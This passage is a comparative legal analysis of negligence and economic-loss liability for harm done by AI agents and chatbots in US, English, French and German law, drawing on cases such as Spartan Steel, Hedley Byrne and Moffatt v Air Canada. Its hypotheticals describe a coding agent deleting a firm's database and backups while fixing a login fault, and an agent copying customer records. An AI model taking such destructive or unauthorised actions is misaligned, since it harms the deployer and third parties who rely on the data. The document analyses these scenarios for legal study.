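| **Case 1, a stranger's agent** | |
| Firm against the stranger | Negligence claim only if the data counts as property |
| Clients against the stranger | No claim |
| **Case 2, the false assurance** | |
| Lender against the business | Possible claim for negligent misrepresentation |
| Lender against application provider or developer | Probably no claim |

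Of the losses in Case 1, the clients' $200,000 is the least likely to be recovered from whoever was careless. Even if a court treats the data as property, the firm's claim against a stranger starts with the $150,000 rebuilding cost. The firm might add what it has to pay its clients under their contracts, arguing that this liability followed from damage to its own property. The clients might have a stronger claim in New Jersey if they could show that the defendant knew, or should have known, whose records were at risk.

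In Case 2, the lender has one advantage over the plaintiff in Ultramares. The business's own agent answered her directly, so she was not one of an unknown number of people who might later see a document. She would still have to show that the business supplied the answer for her to use in a transaction, that it was careless, and that she relied on the answer reasonably. Her claim would be much stronger against a credit-checking service that invites such questions than against a furniture shop whose sales agent happened to answer one. The business might have been careless if it connected the agent to out-of-date records or never tested it on such questions.

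New York's requirement of a known party would be hard to apply here because no human at the business may have known that the lender existed, even though the agent had her name and had read her question. A court would have to decide whether information held only in an agent's log counts as the business's knowledge. If it does not, a business could reduce its risk of liability by removing people from its conversations with the public.

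The developer and application provider are harder to hold liable, because neither gave her information or guidance about this borrower. The New York case *Jaillet v. Cashman* (1923) supports this conclusion. A news service's stock ticker misreported a Supreme Court decision, and an investor lost money trading on the report. The courts rejected his claim because he was only one member of the public who might receive the news. A model that answers millions of people resembles the ticker more than the bean weighers' certificate, although it composes each answer for the person who asked.

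### Lawsuits as federal safety policy

These limits matter for federal policy because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has also argued that existing liability law works better than new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, citing a Bloomberg article). On 9 October, the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

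Legal experts doubt that current law will produce the liability Bessent described. They point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. They also say it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the model should be liable for what it does. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

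In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would not be negligent, so its victims would recover nothing even if it owed them a duty.

The economic loss rule is a more basic obstacle to the administration's policy. A developer whose model injures someone faces ordinary negligence law, but if the model ruins the trade of 40 businesses that have no contract with the developer, most states give them no negligence claim. The threat of their lawsuits therefore gives the developer little reason to be careful. Members of Congress have proposed new forms of developer liability, but a preference for existing law does not close this gap.

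### Barring the defence that the AI acted on its own

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, removes one possible defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence, but it did find an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay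 him $812.02. Utah had passed a similar rule in 2024, but only for violations of its consumer protection laws. A business there cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

AB 316 bars a defence, but it does not create a duty of care. A defence matters only once the claimant has proved every element of negligence, including duty. Suppose the 40 clients in Case 1 sue a developer in California. The developer can rely on the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* to argue that it owed the clients no duty to protect their money, without blaming the AI. The clients then lose, and AB 316 does not help them. The committee noted that claimants must still establish every element of their case. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, agreed that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

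Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an early version might exclude such evidence. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could reasonably have predicted what the agent did. With a highly autonomous agent, the same evidence may support both arguments.

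AB 316 is more useful where the law already recognises a duty. In Case 2, the business could not defend itself against the lender by arguing that its agent misled her on its own initiative. She would still have to prove that the business was careless and that it owed her a duty over what the agent told her.

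## England and Wales: liability where responsibility was assumed

England and Wales share a legal system which, like those of most American states, generally gives no claim to someone who loses only money through a stranger's carelessness. The main exception is assumption of responsibility, under which a person who undertakes a task or makes a statement for someone else can owe that person a duty to protect their money. Judges developed both the rule and the exception case by case. Scotland has its own legal system.

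### The rule against recovery

The severed power cable comes from *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972). Contractors digging up a road cut the cable that supplied a factory making steel alloys, and the power stayed off for more than 14 hours. The factory had to spoil the metal in its furnace to get it out before it set. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the metal's lost value and £400 for the profit the factory would have made on it, but refused £1,767 for four further melts that the power cut prevented. Lord Denning treated the question as one of policy, reasoning that most people put up with power cuts and that it is better for a whole community to bear many small losses than for one contractor to bear them all. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented. He saw no difference in principle between the £400 and the £1,767, because the contractors could have foreseen both losses and both followed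 directly from the cut.

In *Murphy v. Brentwood* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the rule to things that are defective from the start. A council had approved plans for a house with a faulty concrete base. The walls cracked, and the owner sold the house for £35,000 less than its value in good condition. The judges rejected his claim against the council because he had discovered the defect before it injured anyone, and so had lost only money. This is close to the American rule in *East River* and has a similar limit. Lord Bridge thought that if a faulty boiler explodes and damages the house around it, the owner can still sue the boiler's manufacturer. A coding agent that deletes a firm's existing records resembles the boiler, but the comparison helps the firm only if the records are property.

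The claimant must also have owned the damaged property, or had a right to possess it, when the damage happened. In *The Aliakmon* (1986), a buyer of steel coils had agreed to bear the risk of damage during a sea voyage but did not yet own the steel. The buyer could not sue the shipowner for stowing the coils badly. The 40 clients in Case 1 used the firm's database without owning it, so they would probably fail even if English law treated data as property.

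### What counts as assuming responsibility

The exception began with *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), in which an advertising agency asked a question much like the lender's in Case 2. The agency was about to place orders for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower did not. It asked, through its own bank, whether Easipower was financially sound. Easipower's bankers, Heller, replied free of charge that the company was good for its ordinary business engagements. Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

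In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords held that someone who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract or payment. Hedley Byrne still lost, because Heller had given its reference "without responsibility", which showed that it did not accept any.

*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) limited who can rely on a statement. A company's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when it had made a loss. Caparo, which already held some shares, relied on the accounts and took the company over. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to Caparo as an investor, because the audit was meant to let the shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. A speaker owes a duty only if they know that the statement will reach the claimant, or an identifiable group that includes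 the claimant, for a particular transaction or type of transaction. They must also know that the claimant is likely to rely on it.

In *Customs and Excise v. Barclays Bank* (2006), the tax authority obtained court orders freezing the accounts of two companies that owed it money, and notified Barclays. The bank carelessly let about £2.3 million leave the accounts. It knew exactly whom this would hurt, but the House of Lords held that it owed the authority no duty of care, because the court had imposed the task of freezing the accounts on it. Lord Bingham explained that the test for assuming responsibility is objective and depends on how the defendant's conduct would appear, whatever the defendant privately intended. In New Jersey, the clients in Case 1 could argue that an application provider could see whose records were at risk, but in England that knowledge would not be enough.

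A claimant who relies on this exception must usually prove four things:

- The defendant undertook a task or made a statement for the claimant, or for an identifiable group that included the claimant, and knew its purpose.
- The claimant relied on the defendant, and it was reasonable to do so.
- The defendant failed to take reasonable care.
- This failure caused a loss that the undertaking was meant to prevent.

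Courts occasionally relax the second requirement. In *White v. Jones* (1995), solicitors delayed drawing up a new will and their client died before it was ready, so his two daughters each missed out on a £9,000 inheritance. The House of Lords let the daughters sue because otherwise only the client's estate would have had a claim, and the estate had suffered no loss.

In *Henderson v. Merrett* (1994), the House of Lords held that a duty based on assumed responsibility can exist alongside a contract. A professional's client can therefore often sue in tort as well as contract. Lord Goff added that a building's owner ordinarily cannot sue a subcontractor over poor work, because the parties have arranged their contracts so that each claims against the next in the chain. This matters for AI supply chains because deployers, application providers and developers usually have contracts of this kind.

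### The 2026 Legal Statement

Few disputes about harm from AI have reached the English courts. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group with government backing, published a Legal Statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, on how existing law would apply to such disputes. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker, who was in the expert group that supported the drafting, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and lawyers have widely cited the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

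The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, summarising the January 2026 draft, explains that a system is autonomous if it can produce outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. Such a system's outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and its user has limited control over what it produces.

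The taskforce expected contracts to settle most claims between businesses in the supply chain and negligence to cover much of the rest. For economic harm, the draft required a "special relationship" in which one party had assumed responsibility to the other. Its example of such harm was an AI that wrongly predicts a commodity's price, causing a company to make a losing trade. It said economic claims might arise, for example, when professionals use AI in their work or chatbots make false statements. A deleted database does not fit easily into either group.

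#### Developers and application providers

The taskforce thought that the developer of a general-purpose model was unlikely to owe a duty over uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable. The provider of a specialised product is more likely to owe a duty. For example, a company that sells a tool for reading medical scans may owe one to patients if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to notice.

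That example involves physical injury. A victim who has lost only money would also have to show that the company assumed responsibility towards them, and it is hard to see how a developer could have done so for a task it didn't know its model was performing.

The taskforce also suggested that a provider may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. It cited *Tulip Trading v. Bitcoin Association* (2023). Tulip said it had lost the keys to a very large holding of bitcoin in a hack, and it wanted the software's developers to restore its access. The Court of Appeal held that the developers arguably owed owners a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty that normally applies to people such as trustees. One reason was that the developers actively controlled the software by correcting its errors.

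A&O Shearman thinks companies will still issue updates, even if doing so might expose them to liability, because failing to update makes an accident more likely and could itself be careless. *Tulip* is weak support for a general duty on AI companies, because the court decided only that the claim was arguable and the case never went to trial.

#### Harm that nobody intended

The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that developers of more autonomous systems are more likely to be liable. But Whittaker and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* treat the point as one about causation, namely whether the agent's unexpected act breaks the link between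 someone's carelessness and the loss. On that reading, the taskforce's conclusion, like California's AB 316, does not create a duty of care. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce qualified its view, accepting that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous AI liable unless tort law develops further.

Because an AI is not a legal person, the taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for what it does, though an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final version added "non-delegable" duties, which a person cannot escape by giving the work to someone else. Under such a duty, a hospital could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it was not negligent in using the tool. The taskforce's examples concern patients' and employees' safety, so they are little help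 to a victim who has lost only money.

A developer is also unlikely to be liable when someone else deliberately misuses its model. The taskforce compared the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some people will use its knives in crimes. An exception applies to a defendant who has created a "source of danger". The taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for releasing a model without suitable safeguards if it knew that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. Such cases would be rare, especially for general-purpose models.

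A&O Shearman doubts the knife comparison, because a misused model could do far wider damage. It points to *Begum v. Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought a shipbroker might owe a duty after selling a ship for scrap. The broker knew the ship would probably go to Bangladesh, where shipbreaking was dangerous. However, that claim was about a worker's death, and courts would be more reluctant to extend the exception to financial loss.

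#### Products, and what the taskforce left out

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The taskforce thought it would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a car or household appliance. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that pure software and AI supplied as a service, which include most chatbots, are unlikely to count as "goods". The Act also compensates only death, injury and damage to private property, so the firm and its clients in Case 1 would get nothing under it even if an online coding agent counted as a product.

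The taskforce considered only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It left out the economic torts, such as conspiracy and inducing someone to break a contract, which protect financial interests but generally require intention. It also left out competition law, intellectual property, data protection, public authorities' use of AI and the formation of contracts. Because the statement omits data protection, it gives little guidance on Case 5, in which an agent copies customer records.

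### When a chatbot speaks for a business

A claim for negligent misstatement requires a statement made by or on behalf of a legal person. According to HSF Kramer, the taskforce found no English authority on whether an AI tool can make such a statement. It turned to a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised Jake Moffatt a discount.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as a negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that he should have read the page linked in the chatbot's answer, which stated the policy correctly, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest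 and fees. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts even in Canada, and Moffatt was a paying customer, unlike the lender in Case 2.

The taskforce took a similar view of English law. A court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as a business's own if the business presented the chatbot as speaking for it, for example by offering the chatbot on its website as a source of information. A business that merely passes on text labelled as AI-generated, without knowing or believing anything about whether it is true, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy. A&O Shearman adds that such a business may still imply something about how the tool was developed or tested. A model's developer is unlikely to count as the speaker.

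The taskforce would judge whether the business was careless by how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot, not by the wrong answer alone. (Fraud also requires a guilty state of mind, which a careless business lacks.) The draft also addressed a problem that the lender would face in New York. A company can owe a duty to a group, such as visitors to its website, without knowing who a particular visitor is or what the chatbot told them, so no employee would need to have known that the lender existed.

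### Cases 1 and 2 in England

The lender in Case 2 has a reasonable claim. Like the agency in *Hedley Byrne*, she asked whether someone was solvent and lost money because of the answer. If the business offers credit checks and presents its agent as the source, it has probably assumed responsibility for the answer. Vos, who chairs the taskforce and is the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that businesses are likely to be liable if they use a chatbot to give consumers false information that harms them.

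As in the United States, her claim would be much weaker against a furniture shop, partly because a court might think it unreasonable to lend $60,000 on the advice of the shop's sales agent.

A disclaimer might defeat her claim, as one defeated the agency's in *Hedley Byrne*. However, legislation since then lets courts disregard unreasonable or unfair disclaimers. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), the House of Lords did not let a surveyor rely on one against the buyer of a modest house, who had depended on the survey. A general notice that AI can make mistakes might not protect a business that charges for reliable credit information. It would help the furniture shop more, because it would give the lender another reason not to rely on the answer.

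In Case 1, the firm can sue the application provider under their contract, up to any cap. To claim in tort, the firm would have to prove that the provider had assumed responsibility for the records, and the contract may rule that out. A claim against the developer is unlikely to succeed because of Lord Goff's point about chains of contracts. If the agent belonged to a stranger, nobody assumed responsibility to the firm, so the firm would have to show that deleting its data was damage to property.

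The taskforce thought a court could draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant failed to keep records that would have shown why the agent acted. But a court can reduce damages in negligence if the claimant was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring warnings or not stepping in when errors first appeared. A court that held the firm 40% responsible because it kept no separate backup would cut the firm's damages from $150,000 to $90,000.

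The clients' position is worse. They can sue the firm in contract, but *Spartan Steel* is authority against their recovering the $200,000 in negligence from the provider, the developer or a stranger. *White v. Jones* is unlikely to help, because the clients already have a claim against the firm, although that claim is worth little if the firm is insolvent. They would have a better case if the provider had dealt with them directly, for example by assuring them that it would keep their bookings safe. A 1999 Act also lets outsiders enforce a contract term meant to benefit them, but suppliers can exclude that right in their contracts.

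### Whether existing law is enough

The taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Vos argues that businesses will choose English law for their contracts if they know who is liable when things go wrong. Because the taskforce's purpose includes promoting English law but not proposing reforms, its conclusion is mainly that judges can find answers in existing law. In Case 1 the answer is fairly predictable, but it allows the clients to claim only against the firm.

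The taskforce's approach also puts application providers in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". Their customers can sue them, but they may be unable to recover the money from a developer whose terms exclude liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) said large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to remedies, but a small firm that deploys a coding agent has the same weak bargaining position.

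The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, is less confident than the taskforce. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), it warned of "liability gaps", in which nobody is liable for harm caused by an AI system. One reason is that it is unclear what duty each company in a long supply chain owes to the victim. The company closest to the victim may have had little control over the system's design, and a company that shaped the system's behaviour may be several contracts away.

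Foreseeability is another difficulty. Negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. The commission imagined a household robot that injures a child despite passing an enormous number of tests. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, but some accident involving a child is a foreseeable risk of such a robot. As the commission put it, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". Even so, a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution would not be liable.

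The commission did not assume that every liability gap needs filling, because the law also leaves much harm caused by people uncompensated. It raised legal personality for AI as a possible but radical reform, and did not propose it. Granting AI legal personality would remove the taskforce's reason for ruling out vicarious liability.

Reform is furthest advanced in product liability. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for its review, called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The commission's consultation, *Product liability*, opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however customers receive them, and to allow compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. Courts could also presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult.

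These changes would help a consumer whose agent deletes family photographs. They might not help the firm in Case 1, because the 1987 Act is mainly a consumer regime and the firm's database is a business asset. None of the commission's published key proposals would compensate the clients for lost trade alone. The commission expects to make its final recommendations to Parliament in late 2027.

The government may go further on hacking. In its October 2026 budget, it promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Ministers have not said whether they want to let victims sue software companies or impose security obligations on those companies instead.

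## France: one general rule for every kind of loss

In England and most American states, the 40 clients in Case 1 cannot sue the application provider or the developer in negligence, because neither owed them a duty to protect their money. French law has no separate duty requirement of this kind. Under article 1240 of the Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another person must make it good, and article 1241 adds damage caused by negligence or imprudence. The claimant has to prove a fault, damage and a causal link between them. Lost money counts as damage just as a broken machine does, and French law does not treat pure economic loss as a separate category. (Sources from before 2016 call these articles 1382 and 1383.)

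### Applying the rule to AI

The Paris Court of Appeal has published a guidance sheet titled *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?* ("How to compensate economic losses resulting from the use of an AI system"). The June 2025 version describes itself as forward-looking because there is no settled case law on AI and the legislation is changing. It confirms that the kind of interest harmed matters little. It also rules out liability of the AI system itself, so the victim must find a person or company at fault.

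According to the sheet, a breach of the EU's AI Act can count as a fault. But the Act's strictest obligations concern systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, so few of them may apply to an ordinary coding agent. The firm in Case 1 would more likely base its claim on ordinary carelessness, such as releasing an agent that could delete backups without asking anyone.

The Paris Court of Appeal expects causation to be the hardest element to prove, because AI systems are complex and opaque. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but it dropped the proposal in February 2025. The sheet suggests that French judges could do something similar, since the Civil Code lets them draw inferences from serious, precise and consistent evidence. If a provider updates its agent on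 Monday and the agent deletes databases at several firms on Tuesday, a judge could infer that the update caused the deletions without knowing what happened inside the model. New EU product rules, which France must adopt by 9 December 2026, will also make some claims easier to prove, but only for individuals.

### Certain and direct loss

The damage must be certain and direct. A loss is certain if it has happened or clearly will happen. In Case 1, a client with confirmed bookings can prove its loss more easily than one that was hoping for a busy weekend. A loss is direct if it follows closely enough from the fault. The clients lost trade because their own records disappeared, whereas their suppliers lost orders only because the clients had less work. A French court could therefore compensate the clients but not the suppliers. Stapleton's two conditions might lead to a similar result, but the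 French court would decide on the facts of the case rather than apply a rule about who can sue.

If the claimant lost only an opportunity, French courts compensate the lost chance in proportion to its probability. A client that lost a 30% chance of winning a contract worth $20,000 in profit would receive $6,000. The chance must have been real. Bussani and colleagues cite a 1965 decision of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, about a candidate wrongly excluded from a competition. The court accepted that he had suffered a loss because his qualifications and work had given him a serious chance of success.

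### Using someone else's contract

French law also lets someone outside a contract sue over its breach, which English and American law mostly do not allow. If a company breaches its contract with one business and this harms another, the second business can sue in tort and rely on the breach as the fault. *La responsabilité délictuelle en cas de manquement contractuel invoqué par un tiers*, a set of teaching materials by Dercourt, reprints the main decisions on this rule from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases.

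In *Bootshop* (2006), the owners of a commercial building let it to a company, which handed the running of its business to another company, Boot shop. The goods lift did not work, the entrance gate was out of use and nobody maintained the access routes. Boot shop sued the owners for its lost trade. The owners objected that Boot shop had no contract with them and had not shown any fault apart from their breach of the lease. The full court, made up of judges from the different chambers, rejected the objection and held that an outsider to a contract can rely on a breach of it if the breach caused the outsider damage.

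The full court confirmed this in *Bois Rouge* (2020), where the loss was one step further removed from the power failure than in the case of the severed cable. In 2009, a fire at a power plant on the island of Réunion cut off the energy supply to a sugar factory for four weeks. A competing sugar company, which had agreed to share the processing of the island's cane, took on part of the factory's work and suffered operating losses. Its insurer covered the losses and then sued the plant's operator. The court of appeal rejected the claim because nobody had proved that the operator was careless. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision, holding that the operator had failed to supply energy as its contract required and that the insurer did not need to prove any other fault.

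The claimant in *Bois Rouge* was therefore not even the business that lost its power. Because the sugar company had a claim for its financial loss, its insurer could take over that claim.

How much this helps an outsider depends on the kind of promise in the contract. French lawyers distinguish a promise to achieve a result from a promise to make reasonable efforts. Morgan Lewis' *Tortious Liability of Contracting Parties Toward Third Parties* (2026) explains that an outsider can rely on a breach of either. If an application provider guarantees that its agent will never delete data without confirmation, an outsider need only show that the agent did so. If the provider promises only reasonable care, the outsider has to show that the provider was careless.

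### The contract's limits apply too

Until 2024, an outsider could rely on a contract's promises without being bound by its liability limits. The commercial chamber of the Cour de cassation changed this in *Clamageran* on 3 July 2024. The Italian company Aetna had sent packaging machines to a trade fair in Paris, and a related French company had hired Clamageran to unload them. One of Clamageran's employees damaged a machine. Aetna's insurer won €100,000 in the lower courts, which held that the liability limits in Clamageran's standard terms did not bind outsiders.

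The Cour de cassation (2024) set aside the award but left in place the finding that Clamageran was liable. It reasoned that a company agrees to a contract as a whole, including the limits on its liability, and that an outsider who relies on the contract should not be better off than the customer who signed it. The case involved physical damage, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

In December 2025 the same chamber applied the rule to a purely financial loss. An accounting firm kept a security company's books, and the tax authorities later demanded more tax from both the company and its manager. The manager sued the firm for his own loss. The court held that the firm could rely on clauses in its contract with the company that set a deadline for claims, changed the limitation period and required an attempt at conciliation, even though the manager had not personally agreed to them. Morgan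 Lewis asks whether such clauses should bind outsiders who had good reason not to know about them. The clients in Case 1 would probably never have seen the coding agent's terms and could miss a deadline they did not know about.

Morgan Lewis notes that the limits do not apply to bodily injury and should not protect a company guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Reed Smith's *Third party claims for breach of contract under French law* argues that an outsider should also escape the limits by proving that the company broke the general duty to take care, whether or not it also breached its contract. The court has not yet decided this, or whether the limits bind consumers, to whom the law gives special protection.

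The rule may change again. RDC (2024), a contract law journal, reports that scholars have widely criticised the principle confirmed in *Bois Rouge*. Reed Smith would prefer the pre-2006 rule, under which outsiders had to prove an independent lack of care. A 2017 government draft would have restricted these claims by statute, but Parliament has not adopted it. The full court has not ruled on the commercial chamber's limits.

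### Is an AI agent a "thing"?

Article 1242 makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping, without proof of fault. The claimant must prove that the thing caused the damage and that the defendant was its keeper. The keeper is the person with the use, direction and control of the thing, a test that dates from a 1941 case in which the keeper of a stolen car was the thief, not the owner.

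French courts have not settled whether software is a "thing" for this purpose. The French lawyer Métais writes in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?* (2024) that the article could apply to AI systems, but notes that courts require the thing to be abnormal and to have played an active role in the damage. An agent that runs a deletion command clearly plays an active role. Abnormality is harder to prove, because the software may have carried out a valid command exactly as designed, and the reason it chose that command may lie inside the model.

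If an agent is a thing, its keeper is hard to identify. The deployer chooses the task, grants access to systems and can usually stop the agent. But the developer trained the model and may be able to change its behaviour overnight with an update. French lawyers can already divide responsibility in such cases by treating one person as the keeper of a thing's structure and another as the keeper of its behaviour. They developed this distinction for products such as gas cylinders that explode while in someone else's possession.

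Lawyers disagree about how to apply this division to AI. Métais describes a proposal that would make the hardware manufacturer responsible for the structure, meaning the physical machine, and the software developer responsible for the behaviour, meaning the algorithm. He objects that this does not work for AI without a physical body, which includes most of the agents discussed here. The Paris Court of Appeal's sheet instead suggests dividing responsibility between the provider of the AI system and its deployer.

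The Paris version suits agents better, but it may still be difficult to apply. Suppose a deployer asks an agent to fix a login fault, and the agent deletes the database. The model's training made this drastic step possible, the application provider did not require confirmation, and the deployer supplied the password. A court could reasonably blame the structure or the behaviour. If it insisted on a single keeper, it might well choose the deployer, which is the sheet's example of a keeper. The no-fault claim would then be against the company that is often least able to pay.

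### Does the broad rule lead to broad recovery?

The best comparative evidence comes from *Pure Economic Loss in Europe*, edited by Mauro Bussani and Vernon Palmer. Legal experts answered the same 20 hypothetical cases for 13 legal systems. Bussani and Palmer's *The notion of pure economic loss and its setting* explains that the questionnaire never used the term "pure economic loss" because some systems do not recognise it and others disagree about its meaning. The editors also mixed property damage into some cases and varied the victim or the defendant's state of mind to find where each system stopped allowing claims.

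In the first hypothetical, an excavator driver cuts a power cable. The blackout damages a factory's machines and stops its production for two days. According to the French answer in *The case studies* (Bussani and Palmer, 2003), the factory could recover for both the machines and the lost production, from either the driver or his employer.

France allowed a tort claim in 17 of the 20 cases, Bussani and colleagues report, compared with 14 in Belgium, 13 in Italy, seven in Austria, five in Portugal and four in Sweden. They do not give totals for Germany or England, but they do compare results for the main types of case:

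| Type of case | France | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory loses power because someone cut a cable | Yes | No | No |
| A sports club loses money because someone injured its star player | Yes | No | No |
| A contract or statute shifts the loss from the owner or injured person to someone else | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses lose money because an accident closed a public road or market | Yes | No | No |
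| A lawyer's or notary's mistake costs a non-client money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An investor relies on a careless audit | Unsettled | No | No |

France was the only one of the 13 systems that clearly allowed claims for losses from the closed road or market. The three countries agreed only about lawyers and notaries. French law was least certain about auditors, whose mistakes can mislead many investors, so even a general rule did not guarantee recovery for false statements.

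The study is limited as evidence of what victims receive. Its answers are experts' views of what the law would allow in hypothetical cases rather than a count of judgments, and they do not show how much a court would award. Palmer edited the book and co-wrote the French answers. The study predates *Bootshop*, which made claims by outsiders easier, and *Clamageran*, which limited them.

Even so, the French approach weakens the argument that courts would face too many claims without a special rule for financial loss. Bussani and colleagues found that this worry is common where English and German legal thinking is influential, but almost absent where French thinking is. They also point out that France and Belgium do not appear to protect people's bodies and property any less well for lacking such a rule. The requirements that loss be certain and direct may exclude some of the claims that a general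 bar excludes elsewhere, though less predictably.

### Cases 1 and 2 in France

In Case 1, suppose first that the firm deployed the agent itself under a contract that caps the application provider's liability at $50,000. The firm has to sue under the contract, because French law generally does not let one party to a contract sue the other in tort for breaching it. The clients can sue the provider in tort over the same breach, but the cap applies to them too.

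It is not clear how the firm and its clients would share the $50,000. Reed Smith raises the same question about contracts that fix the damages in advance. If a court divided the money in proportion to their losses, the firm would receive about $21,400 of its $150,000, and each client about $700 of its $5,000. To recover more, the clients would have to prove gross negligence or persuade the court that the provider's carelessness was a separate fault that the cap does not cover.

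The firm and its clients could also sue the developer. They could rely on a breach of the developer's contract with the application provider, but that contract may impose few obligations and cap the damages. Or they could argue that the developer was careless, but they would then have to prove a fault in how it trained, tested or released the model, and that this fault caused the deletion.

The claims are simpler if the agent belonged to a stranger. The firm can claim its $150,000 without showing that data is property, as it would have to in England and most American states. The clients can claim their $200,000 if they prove that they lost the trade and that the deletion directly caused the loss. Because no contract limits what the stranger has to pay, the clients may recover more than they would if their own supplier's agent had deleted the records.

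In Case 2, the lender must prove that the business was at fault and that she lent the money because of the answer. She does not have to show that the business assumed responsibility towards her. If she might have made the loan anyway, a court could compensate her for the lost chance to avoid the loss. If the court put that chance at 70%, she would receive $42,000 of her $60,000.

The lender could also sue the furniture shop more easily in France than in England, where her claim might fail because the shop never took on the task of advising her. A French court would ask whether the shop was careless to let its sales agent answer such questions. It could then reduce her damages because she too was careless to rely on the answer.

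## Deleted data, leaks and false statements

The firm in Case 1 must spend $150,000 to rebuild its database. Outside France, its claim against a careless stranger depends largely on whether deleting data counts as property damage. But legal systems also protect some information without treating it as property, through hacking statutes, data protection rights and defamation law. A victim who can use one of these may recover a purely financial loss that ordinary negligence law would leave uncompensated.

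### Is deleted data damaged property?

Deleting a file alters the disk that held it, but the disk still works. A court can treat that alteration as damage to a physical object, but it usually can't treat the lost information itself as damaged property, because ownership traditionally applies to things that only one person can hold at a time.

Section 823 of the German Civil Code makes a careless person liable for harming certain listed interests, such as another person's body or property. Money alone is not on the list, so someone who has suffered only financial loss usually has no claim under it. Section 90 defines a thing as a physical object, so data cannot itself be property. In 1995, however, the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that stored it. A year later, the Regional Court in Konstanz refused compensation for data lost in a power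 failure because electronic data is not a physical thing.

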